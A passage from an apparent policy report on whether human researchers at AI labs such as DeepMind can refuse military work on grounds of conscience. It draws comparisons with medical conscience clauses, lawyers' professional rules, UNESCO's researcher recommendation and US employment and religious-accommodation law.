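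Hugh LaFollette's *My Conscience May Be My Guide, but You May Not Need to Honor It* (2017) separates whether a professional should refuse a duty from whether others must exempt them from it. He thinks refusing is sometimes right even when no exemption is due. On this view, a nurse could act admirably by refusing and still have no grounds for complaint if the hospital replaced her. This directly challenges the DeepMind demand for an exemption.

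Defenders of conscientious refusal mostly dispute the claim about professional duty. Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and philosopher, argues in *Tolerance, Professional Judgment, and the Discretionary Space of the Physician* (2017) that a licence to practise does not oblige a doctor to provide everything the profession accepts and the state permits. He thinks professionals need room for their own judgment and that society benefits when they have it.

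Their positive case rests on integrity. In an earlier article, *What is conscience and why is respect for it so important?* (2008), Sulmasy describes conscience as a commitment to act morally as best one can, together with the judgment that a particular act would violate that commitment. Forcing somebody to act against conscience is therefore worse than frustrating an ordinary preference. Xavier Symons's *Why Conscience Matters* (2022) defends conscientious objection on similar grounds, treating moral integrity as an important human good.

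Without limits, this argument would justify too many refusals. A doctor who sincerely believed it wrong to treat patients of another race would also lose some integrity by treating them, but no hospital should accept that refusal. Sulmasy agrees that tolerance has limits. The disagreement is about where they lie, which depends largely on how a refusal affects other people.

Mark Wicclair proposes a compromise in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011). Doctors may decline to provide a treatment, but they should tell patients about it, refer them or help them transfer if they would otherwise struggle to get it, and never abandon them. Whether a refusal is acceptable also depends on the circumstances. A refusal by one of 20 gynaecologists in a city hospital may cause no trouble, while a refusal by the only doctor in a remote town may leave patients unable to get the treatment.

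Wicclair's approach leaves critics on both sides dissatisfied, because objectors who regard referral as complicity still have to act against their beliefs, and patients still face a delay and perhaps an awkward conversation. It still seems the most reasonable approach for medicine, as long as enough other people are willing to do the work.

### What happens when most doctors object?

In Italy, 57.1% of gynaecologists were conscientious objectors to abortion in 2023, the latest year with published figures, according to the gynaecologists' association AOGOI (2026). The proportion was 60.5% in 2022. It varies widely by region. *La sentenza n. 42/2026 della Corte costituzionale tra obiezione di coscienza* (Lemme, 2026) gives figures of 91.7% for Molise, 78.6% for Sicily, and 25–30% for some other regions.

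Italy's 1978 abortion law lets health workers object by making a simple declaration at practically any time. It still requires hospitals to provide abortions, and makes regional governments responsible for ensuring that they do, if necessary by moving staff.

The Italian health ministry does not think the number of objectors is causing a problem. Its annual report to parliament, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge* (Ministero della Salute, 2026), puts the average workload at 0.8 abortions a week for each gynaecologist who does not object. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of these doctors rose from 1,408 to 1,900, while abortions fell by almost a third. In 2023, 80.4% of abortions took place within 14 days of the woman receiving the necessary certificate, up from 59.6% in 2011, and 92.5% took place in her home region. The ministry attributes any remaining difficulties to how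 regions organise their services.

But according to the same report, only 327 of the 535 hospital sites with an obstetrics or gynaecology department perform abortions. In Molise, each willing gynaecologist performs an average of 5.9 a week. The ministry regards the number of women leaving Molise, Basilicata and Umbria for the procedure as a possible sign of organisational problems. Objection is not the only reason for gaps, since even in hospitals that offer abortion, about a tenth of the gynaecologists who don't object never perform one.

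The ministry's data also can't show how many women failed to get an abortion. Hospitals fill in a questionnaire for each abortion they perform, so women who gave up or went abroad do not appear. The recorded waiting time starts only when a woman gets her certificate, so it leaves out any delay in finding a doctor to issue it. It is hard to separate poor organisation from objection, since a hospital where every gynaecologist objects has an organisational problem as a result.

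The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors compliance with the European Social Charter, has been more critical. Lemme reports that it ruled against Italy in 2013 and 2016. In the 2016 case, it found that women's access to abortion depended on where they lived, which most hurt those too poor to travel. It also found that doctors who performed abortions faced disadvantages at work and a hostile atmosphere. This is a good argument for protecting both doctors who refuse to perform abortions and doctors who perform them, as the Church Amendments do.

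In June 2025, Sicily passed a law to improve access to abortion, requiring hospitals to staff their abortion units with people who do not object and to replace within 120 days anyone who left or became an objector. The national government challenged it. In March 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld the law on the understanding that hospitals consider objections only when assigning staff, not when hiring them. The court said that reserving jobs for non-objectors would violate freedom of conscience, and would not work anyway because a new recruit could declare an objection the next day.

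Lemme considers this a missed opportunity. The court relied on moving staff between hospitals, which takes time and may mean paying outside doctors for each session. Lemme also argues that legislators made the right so broad in 1978 to protect doctors who had joined the profession before abortion was legal and could not have expected to perform it. Few of those doctors can still be practising.

Sweden does not give health workers a right to conscientious refusal. Swedish health authorities would not employ two midwives because they refused to help with abortions. The midwives took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected both in 2020. Countries can therefore legally put patients' access to care first. The Italian evidence suggests that countries that do recognise a right to refuse need to plan for staffing, because a right that works well with a few objectors can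 leave some areas with very few willing doctors if many object.

### What carries over to AI labs?

Barth has proposed extending the medical model to AI developers, and several of its rules would carry over without much difficulty. An employee could declare an objection early, as Doogan and Wood did, so that managers could plan around it. A lab could also protect staff on both sides of a dispute. An engineer who refused to adapt Gemini for an army and a colleague who volunteered would then have the same claim to a fair promotion.

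The argument that doctors chose their duties applies only partly to AI researchers. People who joined DeepMind while Google's weapons pledge was in force had some reason to think they would never have to do weapons work. They resemble the Italian doctors who were already practising when abortion became legal in 1978. Someone who joins after the Pentagon agreement knows much more about what the company does, and so has a weaker claim to an exemption on this ground.

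Governments also allow only licensed people to practise medicine, so a patient whose doctor refuses can't hire an amateur. It is reasonable to expect something from the profession in return for this privilege. AI researchers have no such monopoly, but they also have no professional bodies like those that decide what counts as standard medical care, so nobody outside the company has the authority to say which duties come with the job.

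The medical statutes mostly concern procedures that legislators could list. A hospital knows in advance that an objector to abortion will be unavailable for certain patients. Objections at an AI lab would be much harder to list, partly because the same improvement to a model can serve both a hospital and an air force. The hands-on test from Doogan is also harder to apply to people who train a general model long before anyone decides how to use it.

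The biggest difference from AI work is that a medical refusal directly affects a patient. When a midwife refuses, a particular woman may go without care, which is why the law requires referral and makes an exception for emergencies. When an engineer refuses to adapt a model for an army, the immediate effect is usually a delay for Google or its customer. Supporters of military AI could reply that soldiers and civilians may depend on the system for protection. They might sometimes be right, but the refusal affects those people much less directly. In most cases, an engineer would owe the company reasonable notice and an orderly handover, but would not have to find a willing replacement. An emergency exception would still make sense, for example for an engineer halfway through repairing a dangerous security flaw.

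These differences weaken the ethical case against a right to refuse, but they remove the political reason for granting it. Hale described the conscience clause in the Abortion Act as the "quid pro quo" for a law that let health workers provide a safe and legal service. AI companies have no similar bargain to make, because they can already sell to armies without legislators' help.

A company that grants the right might also try to avoid hiring people who would use it. Hale noted that the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions, refuses to employ anyone with a conscientious objection to them. An AI lab could ask applicants how they feel about military work, and a clause that protected only existing employees would not prevent this.

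## How do lawyers and academic researchers decline work?

American lawyers can turn away almost any client whose cause they dislike, while English barristers must in principle accept any client who asks for them. Academic researchers seldom need permission to refuse work, because they mostly choose their own projects. But an international text gives them a right to withdraw from projects on grounds of conscience, and an Italian law lets them refuse to experiment on animals.

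### What American lawyers may refuse

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules become binding only when a state adopts them, often with changes. A lawyer who breaks the state's version can lose their licence.

Lawyers have a lot of freedom to turn down clients. A comment on *Rule 6.2 Accepting Appointments* in the Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct says that lawyers ordinarily do not have to accept a client "whose character or cause the lawyer regards as repugnant".

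Leaving a client is harder. Under *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation* of the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct, which follows an older version of the ABA text, lawyers must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the professional rules, if poor health materially impairs their work, or if the client dismisses them. They may choose to withdraw in some other situations. The Orange County Bar Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 516 Provides Clarity Regarding Permissive Withdrawal* (2025) explains that one of these is when the client insists on action that the lawyer "considers repugnant".

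A lawyer who withdraws because the client is committing a crime must "reasonably" believe that this is happening, but one who withdraws because the client's plan is repugnant only has to consider it repugnant. The DeepMind campaigners' wording would similarly leave the judgment to the employee.

A lawyer may also leave for any reason if leaving would not materially harm the client's interests. The repugnance ground has no such condition, but if the case is already in court, the judge can order the lawyer to stay. Otherwise the lawyer has to give reasonable notice, hand over the client's papers and allow time to find a replacement.

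In 2023 the American Bar Association added a duty for lawyers to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation", both before accepting a client and while working for one (*Report to the House of Delegates*, 2023). States have been slow to follow. Wernz (2025), in *Quandaries & Quagmires*, notes that Minnesota had not adopted the change, and in March 2026 a committee of the D.C. Bar (2026) proposed extra guidance in the comments to its own rule.

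A lawyer who has to find out what the work is for has a good reason to insist on answers. AI labs have no similar duty. A right to refuse would be more useful if researchers also had a right to ask what their work is for, as in Turner's proposal.

Lawyers have less freedom when a court appoints them. Judges can do this for unpopular clients and for people who can't afford a lawyer, according to the Texas comment on *Rule 6.01 Accepting Appointments by a Tribunal*. Under Model Rule 6.2, a lawyer may try to avoid an appointment only for good cause. The rule gives three examples:

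- Taking the case would probably break the law or the professional rules.
- It would impose an unreasonable financial burden on the lawyer.
- The client or cause is "so repugnant to the lawyer as to be likely to impair" their relationship or the lawyer's ability to do the job.

The third example applies only when the lawyer's disgust is strong enough to make them a bad lawyer for this client, so it protects the defendant at least as much as the lawyer's conscience. Washington State copied the rule in 1985, and neither version has changed since, according to *§13.2 RPC 6.2*. Ohio left out the third example because the general duty to be competent already covers it, according to the notes to *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 6.2*. Critics want the ABA to delete the example too, because they fear it encourages lawyers to put their feelings ahead of their duty and could leave some defendants with nobody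 willing to represent them.

### The junior lawyer's position

A researcher at a frontier lab is more like a junior lawyer in a large firm than a lawyer who picks their own clients. Under the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer*, lawyers remain responsible for their conduct even when following instructions. But a junior who acts on a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty" does not break the rules, even if the supervisor turns out to be wrong.

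This provision gives juniors a defence if they obey a reasonable instruction, but it doesn't require them to obey, as is sometimes assumed. If a partner and an associate disagree about whether the firm has a conflict of interest, and both views are defensible, the associate can go along with the partner without risking discipline. The associate has no such defence if the partner's view is plainly wrong. The Orange County Bar Association's *"My Boss Made Me Do It" Won't Cut It* (2019) therefore advises junior lawyers to judge for themselves whether an instruction breaks the rules. It also cites a 1997 article by Carol Rice, who compared the provision to a soldier's defence of "superior orders" and thought it taught young lawyers the wrong lesson.

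None of these rules stops a firm from penalising an associate who finds a client repugnant but can't point to a breach of professional duty. In practice, the partners who run the firm choose its clients, so an associate with a moral objection depends on their goodwill, as an objector at Google depends on a sympathetic manager.

### The cab-rank rule

Barristers are the specialist courtroom lawyers of England and Wales. Most are self-employed, and clients usually hire them through a solicitor. The cab-rank rule forbids them from choosing between clients on moral grounds, just as a taxi driver has to take the next passenger in the queue.

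The cab rank rule, reproduced in the Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023), requires a self-employed barrister to take a case from a solicitor or other professional client if it suits the barrister's experience, seniority and field, regardless of the client's identity or the nature of the case. St Paul's Chambers' *What Is the 'Cab Rank' Rule for Barristers?* adds that barristers must disregard their own opinion of the client's character, cause or guilt.

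The cab-rank rule has practical exceptions, such as a full diary or work abroad. The Bar of Northern Ireland's *Access to Justice* adds that the barrister must be competent in the field and receive appropriate pay for the rule to apply there. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators in England and Wales, thinks the exceptions make the rule easy to avoid. Legal Futures' *"Relatively straightforward" for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule* quotes the board as saying that the rule "has rarely, if ever, been enforced". A barrister who objects to a client can therefore usually find an excuse, as long as they don't give the real reason.

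In March 2023 some barristers said openly that they would decline work on grounds of conscience. They were among more than 120 lawyers, including solicitors, who signed a "Declaration of Conscience" organised by the campaign group Lawyers Are Responsible. The signatories said they would not work on new fossil fuel projects or help take action against peaceful climate protesters. The Bar Standards Board (2023), which regulates barristers, responded on 24 March by restating the rule and its purpose, which is to give everyone access to legal advice.

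The barristers who signed the declaration announced that they would break the cab-rank rule, and they had no exemption to rely on. Signing did not itself break the rule, which applies only when a barrister receives suitable instructions. LaFollette thinks it can be admirable for a nurse to refuse a professional duty without being entitled to an exemption, and these barristers were prepared to do the same.

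### Why would a profession restrict refusal?

Thomas Erskine made the classic argument against letting advocates refuse defendants in 1792, while defending the radical writer Thomas Paine. In a passage quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?*, he argued that an advocate who refuses to defend someone because of what he thinks of the charge "assumes the character of the Judge". If every good advocate turned down an unpopular defendant, that person would start the trial at a serious disadvantage and might not get a fair hearing, even if each refusal was reasonable on its own.

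The cab-rank rule also protects barristers. Because they don't choose their clients, the public has no reason to assume that they share their clients' opinions, even when a client is a terrorist.

The declaration's supporters can reply that this reasoning doesn't apply to the clients they had in mind. Doughty Street's article points out that prosecutors and energy companies will never go without lawyers. The Legal Services Board also doubts whether the rule helps the people it is meant for. Vulnerable clients often can't pay a barrister's fee and may not know enough about the rule to use it, so it may mainly benefit clients who are already privileged. The American approach seems better targeted in this respect, because it leaves lawyers free to choose their clients until a court finds someone who needs a lawyer and doesn't have one.

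Like the medical argument about abandoned patients, the argument from access is weak for AI labs because one engineer's refusal rarely leaves anyone without help. An exception might arise if a public service depended on a single lab and most of the lab's staff objected.

The protection from blame is more of a problem for supporters of a right to refuse. A Google engineer who works on a military project can say that a manager assigned it. If colleagues could decline without penalty, that excuse would be much weaker, and friends or future employers might ask why the engineer had agreed. Some staff with no strong view about military work might prefer not to have the choice.

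### Why do academics rarely need a right to refuse?

A professor who objects to weapons research can usually avoid it by not applying for the grant. Because nobody assigns professors their projects, universities have had little need for a rule about declining them. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians have less control, since they often work on a project that someone else designed and won the money for. If they object, the outcome depends largely on their supervisor, except in fields such as embryo research where a statute protects them.

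Scientists outside universities have less control still. The journalist David Dickson once worked for the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, a group that wanted scientists to take some of the blame for how others used their work. He recalls that many scientists worked for companies or government departments, including defence ministries, and that these jobs limited what they could say about how their research was used or do to influence that use. Researchers at frontier labs are in the same position, even if they publish papers and attend conferences as academics do.

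Scientific organisations sometimes describe refusal as a duty instead of a right. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, stated that scientists should refuse research with "only harmful consequences for humankind". The academies of more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. It was easy to endorse because hardly any research has only harmful consequences. Someone making a virus more dangerous can say that the work may lead to a vaccine, and a military version of Gemini could also help plan disaster relief.

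### UNESCO's right to withdraw

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, goes further in its *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which its member states adopted in November 2017. Under paragraph 16, researchers should be free to speak about the ethical, human, scientific, social or ecological value of a project. Where the development of science and technology undermines "human welfare, dignity and human rights" or is "dual use", they also have "the right to withdraw from those projects if their conscience so dictates". They have a right and a responsibility to report their concerns.

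This is very close to what the DeepMind staff want, and it is broad because "dual use" usually describes research that can serve both benign and harmful ends. A general-purpose AI model fits that description almost by definition, so a researcher who wanted to withdraw from work on Gemini would not first have to prove that the project violated anybody's rights. The text doesn't specify who decides whether a project qualifies, though, and an employer might read the term more narrowly.

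Other paragraphs fill some of the gaps in the campaigners' wording:

- The Recommendation covers researchers whatever their employer's legal status, along with technicians, support staff and students.
- Employers should protect researchers from retribution and set up ways for them to use their rights, such as ethics review boards.
- An employer that wants to depart from these rights should specify the cases "as explicitly and narrowly as possible".

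The 1974 predecessor, the *Recommendation on the Status of Scientific Researchers*, already contained a right to withdraw on grounds of conscience, but only "in the last resort". The 2017 version drops that phrase, so researchers no longer have to try everything else first, but it adds the condition about harm or dual use. The clause on narrow departures also dates from 1974, as Donders and Tararas explain in *Mainstreaming Science and Human Rights in UNESCO*.

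None of this gives a researcher a legal claim. Donders and Tararas point out that UNESCO's science instruments are not legally binding on states, and that states do most of the monitoring themselves. Governments did have to submit the Recommendation to their competent authorities within a year, as UNESCO's Director-General reminded them in a letter (Azoulay, 2018, *Certified copy of the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers*). Azoulay also asked them to pass it on because it concerned private employers too. After that, governments have to report on their progress every four years, according to UNESCO (2019).

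The Recommendation reaches companies only indirectly, by asking governments to "urge" other employers to follow paragraph 16. Google could ignore it without breaking any law. It is probably most useful to the London campaigners as draft wording for a collective agreement. A union that asked for the UNESCO wording could say that it wanted no more than governments had already endorsed.

### Italy's law on animal experiments

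Italy's Law 413 of 1993, *Norme sull'obiezione di coscienza alla sperimentazione animale*, gives people who oppose violence against all living beings an enforceable right to refuse to take part in animal experiments. It covers doctors, researchers, technicians, nurses and university students, and applies to both public and private laboratories.

Nobody may be disadvantaged for refusing. An employee who objects is entitled to other work at the same grade and pay, but the employer only has to find it within its existing staffing. Laboratories must tell workers and students about the right to object and provide a form for using it. Universities must make the relevant practical classes optional and offer another way to pass the exam.

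The right has limits that would matter at an AI lab. It excuses objectors only from taking part "directly" in activities specifically and necessarily aimed at animal experiments. A technician could refuse to inject the mice, but a statistician who analysed the results would have a weaker case, much like the midwives in Doogan who objected to allocating staff. The objection must also be to animal experiments in general. Somebody who accepted most animal research but thought one experiment was needlessly cruel would not seem to qualify. Similarly, an engineer who objected to one war would struggle under a law written for pacifists.

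Employees must declare their objection when they apply for the job. They can withdraw it at any time, but apart from a six-month window for existing staff in 1993, the law doesn't cover people who develop an objection after being hired. This helps employers plan, but it would be a serious flaw in an AI lab's version. For example, staff who joined Google under its old weapons pledge would have had nothing to declare when they applied. Employers also learn who the objectors are before choosing whom to hire, and an applicant rejected for objecting might find it hard to prove that this was the reason.

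### Rules for the whole institution

Universities more often control research through rules that apply to everyone. An ethics review committee examines a proposed study, usually because it involves human participants or animals, and can require changes or refuse approval. Like a company's ethics board, the committee does not take the researchers' own moral objections into account, and a junior researcher who finds an approved study abhorrent gets no protection.

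These committees may also not examine what concerns an objector. Under US federal rules, boards that review human research should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as research risks. A board could therefore check that volunteers in a drone-control experiment had given informed consent without considering what the drones were for. UNESCO's Recommendation describes a broader role for independent committees, which would assess scientific and technological developments as well as individual studies.

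Some German universities have adopted a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen introduced the first in 1986, and dozens of others followed. Where a clause is binding, it bars everyone at the university from military research, including professors who consider it a duty to help defend the country. The DeepMind campaigners' demand that Google restore its weapons pledge is similar, because the pledge would also apply to everyone.

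Civil clauses have some of the same weaknesses as that pledge. Some are worded more strictly than others, and a university's civilian research on sensors or machine learning can be put to military use by someone else. Germany's constitution also protects freedom of research, so lawyers disagree about whether a university can stop a professor from taking a military grant. In 2024, Bavaria banned civil clauses as part of a law to support the German armed forces.

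A Bavarian scientist who had relied on such a clause to keep military projects out of the department would now need personal protection instead. Company employees have to get that protection from employment law. Germany's highest labour court applied that law in 1989, when drug researchers objected to a medicine that might be used in nuclear war.

### Codes for computing professionals

Computing has professional codes too, and frontier-lab staff might look to them first. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing researchers and professionals, last revised its code in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm and report signs of danger in the systems they work on. If managers don't act, whistleblowing may be necessary. Members should also challenge unethical rules, preferably through existing channels before breaking them. If they do break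 a rule, they must accept responsibility. Members are therefore expected to refuse some instructions, but the code contains no guarantee of protection for those who do.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks its members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. Its code also bars them from retaliating against people who report violations. An older code for software engineers, which the ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society jointly approved in the late 1990s, comes closer to a right to refuse. Under it, managers must not ask engineers to do anything inconsistent with the code or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Even this code more clearly protects engineers who speak up than those who decline the work.

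Both societies can discipline members, and in serious cases expel them. But an AI researcher doesn't need to belong to either one and can keep working after losing membership, whereas a lawyer who loses their licence has to stop practising. The societies also can't discipline Google. If a manager who isn't a member punishes an engineer for following the code, the engineer has no useful way to complain under it.

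The codes may not have much influence on individual decisions either. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work, and told some of them to consider the ACM code. The instruction made no observable difference to their answers. The experiment used written scenarios, so it can't show whether a code helps someone who already objects and wants support in an argument with a manager.

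The IEEE once tried to give its principles legal force. In 1972, Bay Area Rapid Transit in San Francisco dismissed three engineers who had raised safety concerns about its automatic train controls. When they sued, the IEEE submitted a brief arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, and that an employer breaches the contract by dismissing an engineer for fulfilling that duty. The engineers settled before the court ruled on the argument.

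## What can an AI researcher in the United States lawfully refuse?

An AI researcher in the United States may refuse any assignment, but the employer may usually dismiss them for it. The default rule is at-will employment, under which either side can end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. California, home to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, has written this rule into its Labor Code. *Section 2922* (2024) lets either party end a job with no fixed term by notifying the other.

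Suppose a manager at a California lab tells an engineer to adapt the company's model so the US military can use it to select targets. The work is legal, but the engineer believes it is wrong and declines. A clause in her contract could protect her job, because employers and employees can agree to terms other than at-will employment. Without one, she needs an exception made by legislators or judges, few of whom had this kind of objection in mind.

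### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. She had signed nothing except a secrecy agreement, so she was an at-will employee. In the spring of 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer.

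According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the whole team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. Then the marketing division apparently told the team to go ahead, and everyone except Pierce did. The company planned to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it.

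The supervisor took her off the project and asked her to choose another, which is roughly what the DeepMind campaigners want. Her salary stayed the same, but after a meeting in June she believed that her superiors considered her unfit for promotion because of her objection and would soon demote her. She resigned the next day and sued Ortho.

The judges assumed in Pierce's favour that she had lost her job because of the dispute. They also created an exception to at-will employment, under which an employer in New Jersey could no longer dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate could come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and sometimes from a professional code of ethics. But the majority ruled against Pierce without a trial because she had not identified such a mandate.

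Pierce had called saccharin controversial but had not claimed it was dangerous. Ortho could not give the drug to patients without the FDA's approval, so the majority saw no risk in the work she had refused. It also found the oath's promise to do no harm too general to forbid this research. The majority held that an employee who refuses research only because it offends her personal morals has no right to keep her job.

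The majority predicted "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. That fear seems misplaced, since Pierce asked for damages and Ortho could have continued the project with another doctor.

Justice Pashman, who dissented, accepted the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a chance to use it. He listed several codes that restrict risky experiments on people, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Medical Association's guidelines. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of them.

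The engineer in the targeting example would probably have a weaker case than Pierce. Medicine had detailed codes on human experiments, while the ACM's instruction to avoid harm is about as general as the Hippocratic oath. No statute forbids companies from helping the US military select targets. She would have a much better case if the system were meant to direct attacks at civilians, because deliberately killing civilians in war is a federal crime.

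### Refusing to break the law

California's courts protect employees who refuse to take part in crimes. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the state's Supreme Court let a man sue the company, which he alleged had fired him for refusing to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. Not every state offered this protection at the time. The Supreme Court of New Jersey noted that Alabama had given no remedy to a woman who alleged that a hospital fired her for refusing to falsify medical records.

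In California, subdivision (c) of the Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from retaliating against employees who refuse to participate in an activity that would violate a statute, rule or regulation. An employer that retaliates can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, and a court can make it pay the legal fees of an employee who wins the case.

The same section gives more leeway to employees who report lawbreaking, who need only reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law. The subdivision on refusal does not mention belief, and in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) a California appeals court held that the activity an employee refuses to take part in must actually be illegal. That subdivision therefore does not protect an engineer who refuses a surveillance project because she has misread a privacy statute.

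New Jersey gives more protection to employees who make an honest mistake. Its Conscientious Employee Protection Act, passed in 1986, covers anyone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that they reasonably believe is unlawful. The same protection applies if they reasonably believe the activity conflicts with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment (New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Retaliatory action prohibited*, 2023).

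Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist at Mobil, sued under that law. On a trip to Japan in 1989, he told managers at Mobil's Japanese subsidiary that their petrol contained dangerous amounts of benzene and that they should reduce the benzene or stop selling the petrol. Mobil dismissed him within weeks, citing a conflict of interest with his wife's publishing company. A jury believed Mehlman and awarded him almost $7 million.

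In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), a majority of the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the verdict for Mehlman even though the people at risk lived in another country. The majority accepted a Japanese industry guideline as part of the evidence of public policy, and held that Mehlman did not need to have known the policy's exact source when he objected.

This reasoning could help someone who objects to military AI, since the victims of a targeting system will usually be foreigners. If a military regulation required a person to approve each strike, and a company in New Jersey knowingly built a system that skipped the approval, an engineer who refused to help would have a plausible claim. She would have little legal basis for a claim if the system followed the rules and she objected to the killing itself. Laws of this kind protect people who refuse to violate a policy the state has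 already adopted, but most conscientious objectors at AI labs object to work that the state permits or even pays for.

### Do AI whistleblower laws protect refusal?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers with the power to act. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

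These protections cover only staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The risk they report must also be severe, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The definition of such a risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so even an engineer who worked on safety could not use this part of the law to report a lawful targeting system.

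SB 53 creates new legal duties but does not itself protect staff who decline work. Section 1102.5(c) protects employees who refuse to violate those duties. For example, SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so an employee could refuse a manager's instruction to write one.

The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is also about disclosure. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI. As introduced, it covers reporting and helping with investigations but not refusing an assignment.

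Congress has protected refusal in whistleblower laws before. The Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who refuse to do something that the nuclear safety statutes forbid, provided they have told their employer why it is illegal. Legislators could copy that clause into an AI bill, but it would not protect an engineer who objects to lawful military work.

### When does a moral belief count as religion?

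Religious accommodation can protect someone who refuses lawful work, because it depends on the employee's belief. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs and practices unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The Church Amendments explicitly protect moral objections in health care, but Title VII mentions only religion, so people with secular objections have to show that their beliefs qualify as religious.

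The broad definition of religion comes from cases about conscription. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court exempted men whose beliefs had a place in their lives like the one God has in a traditional believer's life. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), it exempted a man because his moral opposition to war was strong enough, even though he had crossed out the reference to religious training on his application.

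The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, adopted this standard for workplaces. Its *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of Religion* (1980), in the Code of Federal Regulations, define religion to include moral or ethical beliefs that people sincerely hold "with the strength of traditional religious views", even if no religious group shares them.

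The EEOC's *Section 12* (2021), the agency's compliance manual on religious discrimination, excludes personal preferences and social, political and economic philosophies from its definition of religion. A religion typically concerns "ultimate ideas" about life, purpose and death, and is a comprehensive system of belief. A political opinion can still count as religious if it is part of such a system.

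Commentators disagree about how far Title VII protects secular conscience. Mollman (2026), in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*, reports that the EEOC's position covers sincerely held "religious, ethical or moral beliefs", which suggests that a moral belief is enough. But Whittney Barth, a law professor at Emory University, says in an interview with Van Witsen (2026), *Q&A*, that Title VII does not cover purely political or social beliefs and that "there must be a religious component".

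The regulation's text supports a position between the two. Secular ethics can count as religion, but only if it matters to the person the way faith matters to a believer. Judges can be strict about this, and they do not have to follow the EEOC's guidance. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), a hospital worker had refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might harm his body. A federal appeals court decided that his objection rested on a medical opinion and an isolated moral teaching, so Title VII did not protect it.

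For the engineer who refuses to work on targeting, the outcome would therefore depend heavily on her reasons:

| Why she refuses | Does Title VII protect the belief? |
|---|---|
| She is a Quaker and believes God forbids her to help anyone kill | Yes, if she is sincere |
| She has no religion but has lived for years by a philosophy of non-violence | Probably, though her employer could dispute it |
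| Her faith allows some wars, but she believes it forbids this one | Probably, though she would have to show that the objection is more than political |
| She thinks the government's policy in this war is wrong | No |
| She joined when the company had a pledge against weapons work | No |

The London campaigners' phrase "personal moral or ethical standards" could cover everyone in the table, but Title VII would exclude many of the people who have protested at Google unless their views on a particular war or customer were part of a more comprehensive belief system.

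Employers can challenge an employee's sincerity but seldom do. According to the EEOC, conduct that contradicts the professed belief is relevant, but employees do not lose protection just because they follow their beliefs imperfectly. If the engineer worked on missile guidance without objection the year before, she should expect her employer to ask what changed.

### The worker who would not make tank turrets

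Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel for industrial uses at an Indiana foundry. His employer closed that operation and moved him to a department that made tank turrets. The other departments also made weapons, and the company would not lay him off, so he quit. Indiana then denied him unemployment benefits.

In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a man who was willing to produce steel that others might turn into weapons, but not to make turrets himself. A colleague of the same faith saw nothing wrong with the turret work, but the judges declined to decide whether Thomas had drawn a reasonable line or which man understood their religion better.

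An American engineer with a religious objection could accept work on a general-purpose model but refuse to train it further for military targeting, and a judge who followed Thomas would not ask whether the distinction made sense. British judges took the opposite approach in Doogan, where they decided for themselves which of the midwives' tasks were too remote from an abortion for them to refuse.

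Thomas won only state unemployment benefits, not his job back. The ruling rested on the constitutional right to religious freedom, which limits governments and not private companies. It also did not cover secular objections. Indiana's highest court had described his refusal as a "personal philosophical choice", and if the Supreme Court had agreed, he would have lost.

### How much inconvenience must an employer accept?

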